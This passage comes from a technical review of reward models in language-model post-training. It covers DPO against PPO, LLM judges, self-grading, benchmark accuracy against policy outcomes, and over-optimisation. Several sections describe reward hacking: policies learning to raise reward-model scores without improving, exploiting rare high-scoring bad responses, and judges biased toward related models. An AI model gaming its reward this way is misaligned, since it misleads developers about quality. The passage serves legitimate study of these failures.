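| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
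| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row counts against any blanket claim that explicit models generalise better, because after training on chat, the implicit reward was about ten points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The studies also disagree about familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found a tie and Razin and colleagues found a ten-point gap for chat.

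In a pipeline, however, a reward model most often ranks candidate responses to the same prompt, and the evidence favours explicit reward models for this task. The candidates often say much the same thing in different words, so a scorer that is sensitive to wording will rank them badly.

### Fresh responses or a better scorer

A more accurate scorer is useful only if it leads to a better policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets. DPO used the labelled pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on those same pairs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

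The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Average scores for DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets, and DPO on the best dataset beat PPO on any of the other four tested with both methods. A developer with one excellent dataset and little computing power could reasonably use DPO instead of PPO.

PPO can also train on unlabelled prompts, which DPO can't, but these prompts are useful only if the reward model can score the answers accurately. Ivison and colleagues trained on questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers. Accuracy on the benchmark's test questions rose from 46% to 62%. However, the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse on prompts from outside that dataset, and adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture didn't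 raise the overall average.

The 0.7-point advantage could come from the reward model, the new responses from the policy, or the change of training algorithm, because PPO introduces all three at once. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in algorithm by using DPO throughout. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with the policy and the reward model starting from the same SFT checkpoint and using the same human preferences. The offline version trained on the original pairs. For the online version, the policy generated 25 new summaries per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair.

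Online DPO led by roughly 10 to 12 points in win rate, however much of the preference data the researchers used. It also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels. Because GPT-4o judged the summaries, Swamy and colleagues checked whether online training was just exploiting the kinds of summaries GPT-4o favors. They measured how well each policy fitted the human preferences, with a penalty for drift from the reference model, and the online policies still scored better.

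This still doesn't separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the scorer, but two other experiments help to do so. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the SFT policy's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. They trained a reward model on those choices and used it to label new summaries from the same SFT policy. Training on these labels worked about as well as offline DPO, so changing the source of the labels did not help. When the summaries came from the policy already trained with DPO, the reward model's labels improved that policy.

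In the other experiment, Lin and colleagues gave both versions fresh responses and changed only the scorer. A 2-billion-parameter model had a length-controlled win rate of 10.09% on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds on new responses raised this to 11.13% when the DPO policy's implicit reward labelled the pairs, and to 13.86% when an explicit reward model did. Fresh data with the weaker scorer therefore added about one point, and the better scorer added another 2.7. These results come from one small model on one benchmark, so the proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

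Together, the experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from combining a reward model with new responses from the policy. A reward model adds little when it relabels the kind of response that people have already judged, but it becomes useful once the policy has changed and its new responses have no labels.

### Why the detour through a reward model helps

These gains are odd because the reward model was trained on the same pairs as the policy, and processing data can't add information about human preferences that the data lacked. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, then training through a reward model produces the same policy as training directly on the pairs. Since gains appear in practice, something in real training must break that equivalence.

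One possible explanation for the reward model's advantage over offline DPO is that the extra samples make training easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. The preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap. On this account, a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, so a simple rule for judging summaries can be learned from fewer examples than a rule for writing them. Training against the learned reward model then narrows the search to policies that are best by some simple rule, whereas offline DPO has to search all policies.

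If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They cut the summaries to two words, which leaves little planning to do, and online DPO gained only about one point over offline DPO. They also replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Computing that overlap requires the reference summary, so a model that can do it could also write the summary out. Online DPO gained nothing there, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so there was room to improve.

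These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the hypothesis. However, there is also very little difference between two-word summaries for a reward model to score, and all the experiments concern summarisation.

Razin and colleagues agree that the gap may explain why policies differ, but deny that it explains why implicit rewards are less accurate. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit version, even though the implicit model could not produce a single valid route.

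A policy can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ and β are both 1. A policy that found a valid route once in a million attempts could therefore learn to score every valid route above every invalid one and still find a valid one fewer than three times in a million. The two accounts are compatible if sensitivity to wording explains the difference in accuracy and the generation–verification gap explains some of the difference between policies.

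### A general model as judge

A capable language model can label fresh responses without any extra training, which removes the main objection to DPO on a fixed dataset. NVIDIA began this way with Nemotron-4 340B, using a language model as the judge and keeping only the pairs where it picked the same response regardless of which was shown first.

Suppose the judge decides 40% of pairs purely by position and the other 60% by content, and gets 80% of the content-based decisions right. If the better response is equally likely to come first or second, a single verdict is right 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time. Swapping the order exposes every decision made by position, because the judge then picks the other response. The developer discards those pairs and keeps the remaining 60%, of which 80% are labeled correctly. This check probably discards mostly pairs whose responses are close in quality,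 and it can't detect a bias that doesn't depend on order, such as a preference for longer responses.

NVIDIA switched to its own reward model because it scored 87% on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, against 54% for the judge it replaced. Guessing would score 50%, so that judge was nearly useless on hard pairs, but the best general models scored higher. NVIDIA also reports scores in this category from 60.3% for Claude 3 Opus to 80.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with three versions of GPT-4 between 70% and 76%. The reward model led Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of these general models, by 6.5 points, compared with 33 points over the judge it replaced.

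The reward model did not lead on easy chat comparisons, where it scored 95.8% and GPT-4o scored 96.6%. On RewardBench's collection of older test sets, it scored 67.4%, below all three versions of GPT-4, which scored between 70.9% and 73.6%. NVIDIA attributes this to not having trained on the data that accompanies those sets. If that is right, the reward model's advantage depended on how closely the test resembled its training data.

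General judges have also improved since 2024. With enough reasoning, o3-mini beat a well-trained scalar model on JudgeBench, and NVIDIA itself moved to reward models that write out their reasoning. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence that a trained scalar model is more accurate than a strong general judge today.

The difference in compute is easier to defend. Scoring 30 candidates for each of 100,000 prompts takes 3 million judgements. A scalar model needs about as much compute for these as it takes to generate 3 million tokens, whereas a judge that writes 300 tokens before each verdict would generate 900 million, or 1.8 billion with the order-swapping check.

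Training a reward model also lets a developer decide whose preferences count. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy for clinical counselling with a reward model built from the judgements of clinical psychologists. A developer could instead give a general judge a rubric, but a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating language-model responses, even with a shared rubric. Comparing responses may capture some of what experts find hard to put into words, although any disagreement among the experts will also carry over to the reward model.

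A judge can also work alongside a reward model. During training, Baldo and colleagues had a language model look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and write a penalty for each. A judge checked every response against the current list and deducted half a point for each match. Late in training, counselling policies averaged 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations. For creative writing, the figures were 60.8 and 56.0 on a separate benchmark. This method uses the judge to spot faults that have already been described, which judges do well. The main comparison was with the reward model alone, so it doesn't show how well a judge would have worked by itself.

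### A policy that grades itself

In a self-rewarding system, the policy also judges its own responses, either by comparing them when prompted or through its implicit reward. Developers do not need to train a second model or keep one in memory, and they need no new human labels after the start. If the policy generates its judgements as text, they may also improve as the policy does, unlike those of a fixed reward model.

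When the policy judges its own responses, the developer loses an independent check. A policy that has learned a common misconception may state it in a response and then approve that response for the same reason. Sampling more candidates doesn't help if all of them contain the mistake and the judge shares it. The developer also loses a consistent scale, because training changes the judge between rounds, and a 4 out of 5 in the third round comes from a different judge than a 4 in the first.

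Implicit rewards are circular because they measure how much training has already raised a response's probability. Suppose training has moved one response from 1% to 4% and another from 10% to 12%. With β = 1, their implicit rewards are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18. The first response is therefore chosen, and the next round of training makes it even more likely, whether or not the original increase was justified.

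Self-grading can still work to some extent. Swamy and colleagues found that using a DPO policy's implicit reward to pick the best of several of its own summaries raised the win rate, but a separate reward model ranked the summaries significantly better. In Lin and colleagues' AlpacaEval experiment, labelling with the implicit reward added 0.93 points in the first extra round and 0.11 in the second. These results cover only implicit rewards. A strong policy that reasons through its verdicts might grade itself much better.

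A separate reward model isn't fully independent of the policy. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, it started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same labels, so its advantage there came from its form, not from outside knowledge. But its weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so it can be tested once and the result relied on afterward, at least for responses like those in the test.

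Preference leakage is a wider form of the same problem, in which a judge is biased towards models related to it, such as a model from the same family or one trained on the judge's output. If GPT-4 writes the training responses for a smaller model, the smaller model may pick up GPT-4's phrasing and structure. A GPT-4 judge may then rate the smaller model's responses highly because they resemble GPT-4's, and a developer would wrongly take the high ratings as evidence of quality.

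Labels, as well as responses, can carry the bias. UltraFeedback's preference labels came from GPT-4, and AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. Lin and colleagues train on UltraFeedback and test on AlpacaEval, so part of any gain may come from learning GPT-4's preferences more closely. An explicit reward model trained on such labels would learn the same preferences, so using a separate network doesn't remove the dependence on GPT-4. Developers have a better chance of noticing this dependence if they use human labels, or run a final test with people or an unrelated judge.

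### What a verifier leaves unjudged

When a program can check the answer, it is usually a better judge than any of these models. It doesn't favor particular writing styles or the outputs of related models. Baldo and colleagues note that training can continue much longer with verifiable rewards than with preference models, whose scores the policy eventually learns to raise without writing better responses. A developer training only on mathematics with known answers has little reason to build a reward model for correctness.

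However, someone has to supply a verifier with an answer or a set of tests for each problem. Counselling, creative writing and most everyday conversation have no such standard to check against. Even in mathematics, a verifier passes a clear explanation and a page of false starts equally if both reach the right answer.

Pass-or-fail results can also leave a prompt with no preference pair. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The chance that all eight pass is the same for a problem it solves 95% of the time. A reward model can still rank the responses in either case, though its ranking of eight wrong answers may reflect only how convincing they look. Combining a verifier with a reward model makes more sense for easy problems, where the verifier can remove wrong answers and the reward model can choose the clearest of the right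 ones.

The table compares a developer's options for labeling or selecting responses. A reward model that writes out its reasoning costs as much to run as an LLM judge.

| Method | Cost per judgement | Human labels | Tasks covered | Independence from the policy | Inspection and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scalar reward model | One pass | Thousands of comparisons or ratings, unless another model supplies them | Open-ended tasks that resemble its training data | Separate, fixed weights, but often a shared base model or data | Gives no reasons; can score responses from many policies |
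| DPO on fixed pairs | None in training; two passes to score a new response | Existing preference pairs, from people or models | Tasks that the pairs cover | None, since the policy supplies the implicit reward | People can read the pairs; the implicit reward is reusable with its reference model |
| LLM-as-judge | One token to hundreds, doubled by order swapping | None for the judging itself | Almost any task the judge understands | Good if the judge comes from an unrelated family | Can give written reasons; a new prompt adapts it to a new task |
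| Self-rewarding policy | Two passes, or the same as a judge | Only for the initial training | Tasks the policy can judge | None | Can give written reasons; the standard shifts as the policy trains |
| Verifier | Tiny for an answer key, large for long software tests | None per response, but an answer or test per problem | Tasks with a checkable result | High, unless the policy can tamper with the test | Readable code; reusable on the same kind of task |

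## How well accuracy tests predict a useful reward model

Developers can test a separate reward model before they train a policy on its scores. The usual test takes pairs of responses in which a person or program has already identified the better one, and counts how often the reward model gives that response the higher score. The test costs far less than a training run, so developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy. This makes sense only if the more accurate of two reward models usually trains the better policy, and several studies have found cases where it doesn't.

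### How the tests are built

*RewardBench* (2024) established the format for these tests. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, so guessing scores 50%. Many pairs come from existing chat benchmarks, with labels the researchers checked by hand. Others pair working code with buggy code, or a refusal with an answer to a request that may or may not be harmful. By late 2024 the best reward models scored above 93%, so their scores barely distinguished them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores were even associated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

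Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that such tests often pair a better response from a strong language model with a worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses in most pairs. For chat, the researchers had it insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, it answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer.

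Each response then appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in another three, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

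The best of nearly 40 models in 2024 averaged 70.1% overall, but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons and 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs. A model that couldn't follow the mathematics would score about 50% on those pairs, so this one was choosing by style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct seems to have had the opposite bias, favouring plain responses, since it scored 69.4% on the hard comparisons and 57.5% on the easy ones. A high score on the hard comparisons alone therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores style.

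Scores have risen a lot since then. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, report 87.1% on RM-Bench and call it the state of the art. Their comparison omits the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, whose average on this test is at least 90% if its score for matching styles lies between the easy and hard scores given earlier.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving most prompts one correct response and three incorrect ones, so that guessing scores 25%. A reward model that ranks any single pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will rank the correct response above all three others only 73% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions,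 mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

A sixth category, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.5 and "brown" 1.2. Both correct answers score higher than "brown", but the gap between "red" and "green" is 1.5 points, while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.3. Training on these scores would reward a policy more for switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green". The Ties score therefore depends partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap among the correct ones.

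Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model has the highest score in the paper's table, 84.1%, but it scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

### Good for choosing responses, weaker for training

Malik and colleagues first tested whether these scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-16 selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is strong evidence, though picking one response from 16 is close to what the benchmark tests. The 113 models also ranged from poor to excellent, and a high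 correlation over such a wide range doesn't mean the benchmark can separate two good models.

Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of results in policy training. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model using PPO with 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training, and DPO on the same kind of preference data raised that to 60.3. PPO reached about the same level as DPO with every suitable reward model that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on RewardBench 2.

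A reward model was suitable if it started from the same family of checkpoints as the policy and its training prompts resembled those used for PPO. When either condition failed, the policy did significantly worse, and some of the most accurate reward models barely improved it. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. The researchers recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model.

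The evidence for RM-Bench comes from four reward models and the policies trained with them using PPO. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between reward model accuracy and policy results on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51). They used the hard comparisons to predict mathematics and safety results but the matching-style comparisons to predict code results, explaining that code usually comes in one style. Using different comparisons for different tasks makes a correlation from four reward models less convincing.

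### Why the spread of scores matters

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write, the policy gets almost no signal about how to improve, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

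Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, each 25% of the time, and two reward models rank them identically. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, and the policy turns these numbers into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling. One step of gradient training changes each number by

step size × probability × (score − average score).

The table shows the effect of a single step of size 1, starting from equal probabilities.

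| Response | Wide scores | Narrow scores | Probability after training on wide scores | Probability after training on narrow scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 38% | 26% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 30% | 26% |
| C | −1.0 | −0.1 | 18% | 24% |
| D | −2.0 | −0.2 | 14% | 24% |

Both reward models are perfectly accurate if A is best and D worst, but the policy learns far more from the first. Best-of-4 selection would keep A with either model, because it uses only the order of the scores. A rule that pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest for DPO would likewise pair A with D in both cases. RPO would train the policy to match the score margins, which differ between the two models.

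Multiplying the narrow scores by ten would fix this example, but real training has to estimate the gradient from a few sampled responses. When the true differences are small, random variation can dominate the estimate, and multiplying the scores enlarges that variation too. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, and the trends stayed the same. Putting all reward models on a common scale also doesn't help if a model has a normal range overall but uses most of it on responses the policy never writes, such as gibberish.

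They measure reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, with each response weighted by how often the policy writes it. The variance is 2.5 for the wide scores and 0.025 for the narrow ones. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of this variance. A hundredfold drop in variance therefore multiplies the minimum time by about 4.6, other things being equal.

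They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate model can misrank all the other responses as long as it scores one good response far above them, because training then moves the policy quickly towards that response. The proof assumes the simple policy described above and exact gradients. It shows that accuracy alone can't guarantee fast training, but it doesn't show that accurate reward models are usually bad.

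The same reasoning implies that the best reward model depends on the policy. If a reward model assigns different scores only among responses that one policy often generates and another almost never does, the first policy will learn from it and the second will hardly change.

Razin and colleagues tested the argument on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as a substitute for human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved its scores closer together. The table gives three of the five trained models, the sixth and ArmoRM on a common scale.

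| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

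The squeezed model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. Even ArmoRM's own scores were at first a worse training signal than the scores of some models that only approximated them. Across all the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses had a correlation of −0.51 with that improvement, which was negative partly because the researchers included a perfectly accurate model they had deliberately weakened. A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

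The advantage of a wide spread was mainly speed. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest gains in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model's accuracy was low.

Some ranking errors also harm training less than others. For example, misranking two responses that the policy almost never generates should have little effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) introduces versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm. These usually correlated better with the final policy's performance than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

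### More accurate judges, worse policies

Generative reward models have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) trained two Qwen3-8B policies in the same set-up, each with a different judge. The judges had similar benchmark scores, and the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other's performance collapsed.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) is a larger-scale study of this gap between a good evaluator and a good source of rewards. It used creative-writing prompts and Qwen3 models throughout.

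The researchers started with pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, with votes showing which was more popular. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 of these pairs. This "gold" judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and the researchers then used its judgments as the standard of quality. They relabelled about 21,800 other story pairs with it and used those to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

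Each size of judge came in two versions. Answer-only judges were trained by imitation to output A or B. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size.

The researchers then used the smaller judges to train policies with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters through online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories per prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. Pairs were discarded if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories, which the gold judge later compared with others to produce Elo ratings.

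Policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating than those trained with thinking judges in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead at the peak was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The exception was the smallest policy, which peaked 35 points higher with the thinking judge. The researchers estimated the uncertainty from the stored comparisons, and five of the eight gaps were clearly above zero. These estimates don't include the variation that repeating the training would produce.

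More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. The accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter thinking judge rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version.

Raychev and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Two judges with the same error rate can mislabel different pairs, and some wrong labels may change the policy much more than others. The pairs that matter are also generated by the policy, and they become less like the Reddit stories as training goes on. The study did not test whether this caused the reversal.

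It also does not show that reasoning makes a judge a worse source of rewards. The thinking judges differed from the answer-only judges in both training method and format, so either could explain the result. The gold judge was an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share preferences with the answer-only judges it helped to train. When the researchers had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, which is too close to half to show which kind wrote better stories.

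Repetition is another reason to doubt the ratings. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect how widespread this repetition is, but a person who read several stories would notice it at once. There is therefore good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs failed to predict the gold ratings, but much weaker evidence that the answer-only policies wrote better stories.

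### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative judge can give reasons for its verdict, so developers can check both. Wang and colleagues took preference data in which human experts had explained their choices, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. They asked 19 language models to judge the same pairs and list five reasons each. Another model matched these reasons one-to-one with the experts' points. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of expert points that it recovers.

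In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred Response B because Response A never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose B, so an accuracy test would give them both full marks, but their reasons differed. The larger model, o3, checked the lengths and noticed the missing name, matching three of the experts' four points. The smaller o3-mini matched none of them, and instead praised B for its emoji and for labelling its slogans "Under 100 Characters".

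Across the whole dataset, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. Wang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its aims. Their results show that the models judged shallowly, but give no evidence that they intended to deceive.

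Training a 30-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. A second judge was rewarded only when its verdict was right, and received a larger reward for better reasons. Its rationale consistency rose to 0.37. The two judges' verdicts were almost equally accurate during training.

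A policy was then trained with each judge. On Arena-Hard v2, the policy trained with the second judge scored 69.1% in creative writing, and the other scored 62.0%. On hard general prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, with overlapping margins of error.

These results support checking a judge's reasons, but either accuracy benchmark would also have led a developer to the better judge. The second judge scored higher on both RM-Bench (87.1% against 84.9%) and JudgeBench (82.0% against 75.7%). Measuring rationale consistency also requires written explanations from human experts. And because a judge may write reasons that had no influence on its verdict, a high consistency score is weaker evidence about the judge's quality than a low one.

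### What to measure for a particular pipeline

A public benchmark is a reasonable way to reject poor reward models, particularly for best-of-n selection. To choose among the good ones, a developer needs to measure their accuracy on the current policy's responses. The developer can sample pairs of responses to the pipeline's prompts, have people or a verifier pick the better response in each pair, and see how often each reward model agrees. With 400 pairs, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. This sample is probably large enough to detect a gap the size of the one between 66.0% and 58.7% in Razin and colleagues' table, but not a gap of two points. The developer should repeat the test with new responses after each round, because the policy will have changed.

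For reinforcement learning, the spread of scores within each prompt also matters. A developer can score 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, put the reward models' scores on a common scale and compare the standard deviations. Prompts where the scores hardly differ will contribute little to training. The responses have to come from the policy itself, since those in a dataset can be misleading. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of an open language model, compared several prompt datasets using a Skywork reward model. HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between chosen and rejected responses, but the reward model had trouble scoring the policy's own answers to HelpSteer3 prompts consistently. The developers used prompts from another dataset for the final run.

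Neither measurement can replace a trial run. A developer can train the policy briefly with each of the two or three best reward models and have people, or a judge from an unrelated model family, compare the results. One snapshot per run is too few for this comparison. In Raychev and colleagues' study, a policy trained with a specially trained thinking judge led one trained with an off-the-shelf judge by 163 Elo points at step 450 and trailed it by 41 at step 460. Reading a few dozen outputs together also helps, since faults such as a shared opening line don't show up in any single comparison.

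## Over-optimisation: when a higher score means a worse response

Over-optimisation can happen even with a well-tested reward model, in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

Researchers study over-optimisation by tracking two rewards. The proxy reward is the score that selection or training raises, and the gold reward is a separate standard that they treat as the truth.

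### Random error shrinks the gain but does not reverse it

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random error, and the two parts are independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show what a high score is then worth:

expected gold reward = average gold reward + (proxy reward − average proxy reward) × V_gold / (V_gold + V_error),

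where V_gold and V_error are the variances of the two parts. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, as in the earlier example of choosing among four or sixteen candidates. If the error has three times the variance of the gold reward, only a quarter of a response's lead is real.

This shortfall is called regressional Goodhart. A developer who takes the score at face value will expect too much gold reward, but more selection is never harmful. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward.

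Quality declines only if something breaks these assumptions, such as rare but very large errors. Suppose quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point, except that one response in 1,000 is three points worse than average and contains something that makes the reward model score it ten points above average. The table gives the expected quality of the highest-scoring response, relative to the average response.

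| Candidates | Random error only | With one freak response in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but gets a very high score from the reward model. A set of four candidates will include such a response only 0.4% of the time, but a set of 1,000 will include at least one 63% of the time, and the reward model will always pick it. An accuracy test on a few thousand ordinary pairs would contain only a handful of these responses, so the reward model could pass it easily.

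Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds in the reward model's training data, such as longer answers being better, stops holding for the more extreme responses that optimisation produces. Because the policy moves towards those responses, the reward model's errors no longer average out.

### The experiment with a gold model

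Fitting a curve to over-optimisation takes far more judgements than researchers can afford to collect from people, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, measuring the gold reward as they went.

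One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, its top choice was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward doesn't fall steadily on a single question, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model is also flawed, since it scored the potholes answer above the sponge.

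### What best-of-n costs in KL divergence

The curves plot the gold reward against the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence without any measurement. If u is the fraction of the policy's possible responses that have a lower proxy reward than a given response, best-of-n produces that response n × u^(n−1) times as often as a single sample would. The top response, where u is 1, becomes n times as likely, and a middling response becomes much rarer.

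The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the responses that best-of-n selects. The average of ln u over those responses is −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence is therefore 0.64 nats for four candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats. The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite a proof that the formula gives an upper bound in general. For example, if a policy always wrote the same response, the divergence would be zero however many times a developer sampled it.

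### Two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d).

The researchers fit α and β separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. This β is different from the KL penalty coefficient in earlier formulas. The gap between α and the faster rise of the proxy reward reflects regressional Goodhart, and β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart.

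For best-of-n, the gain αd − βd² has slope α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The gain peaks there at α²/(4β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out.

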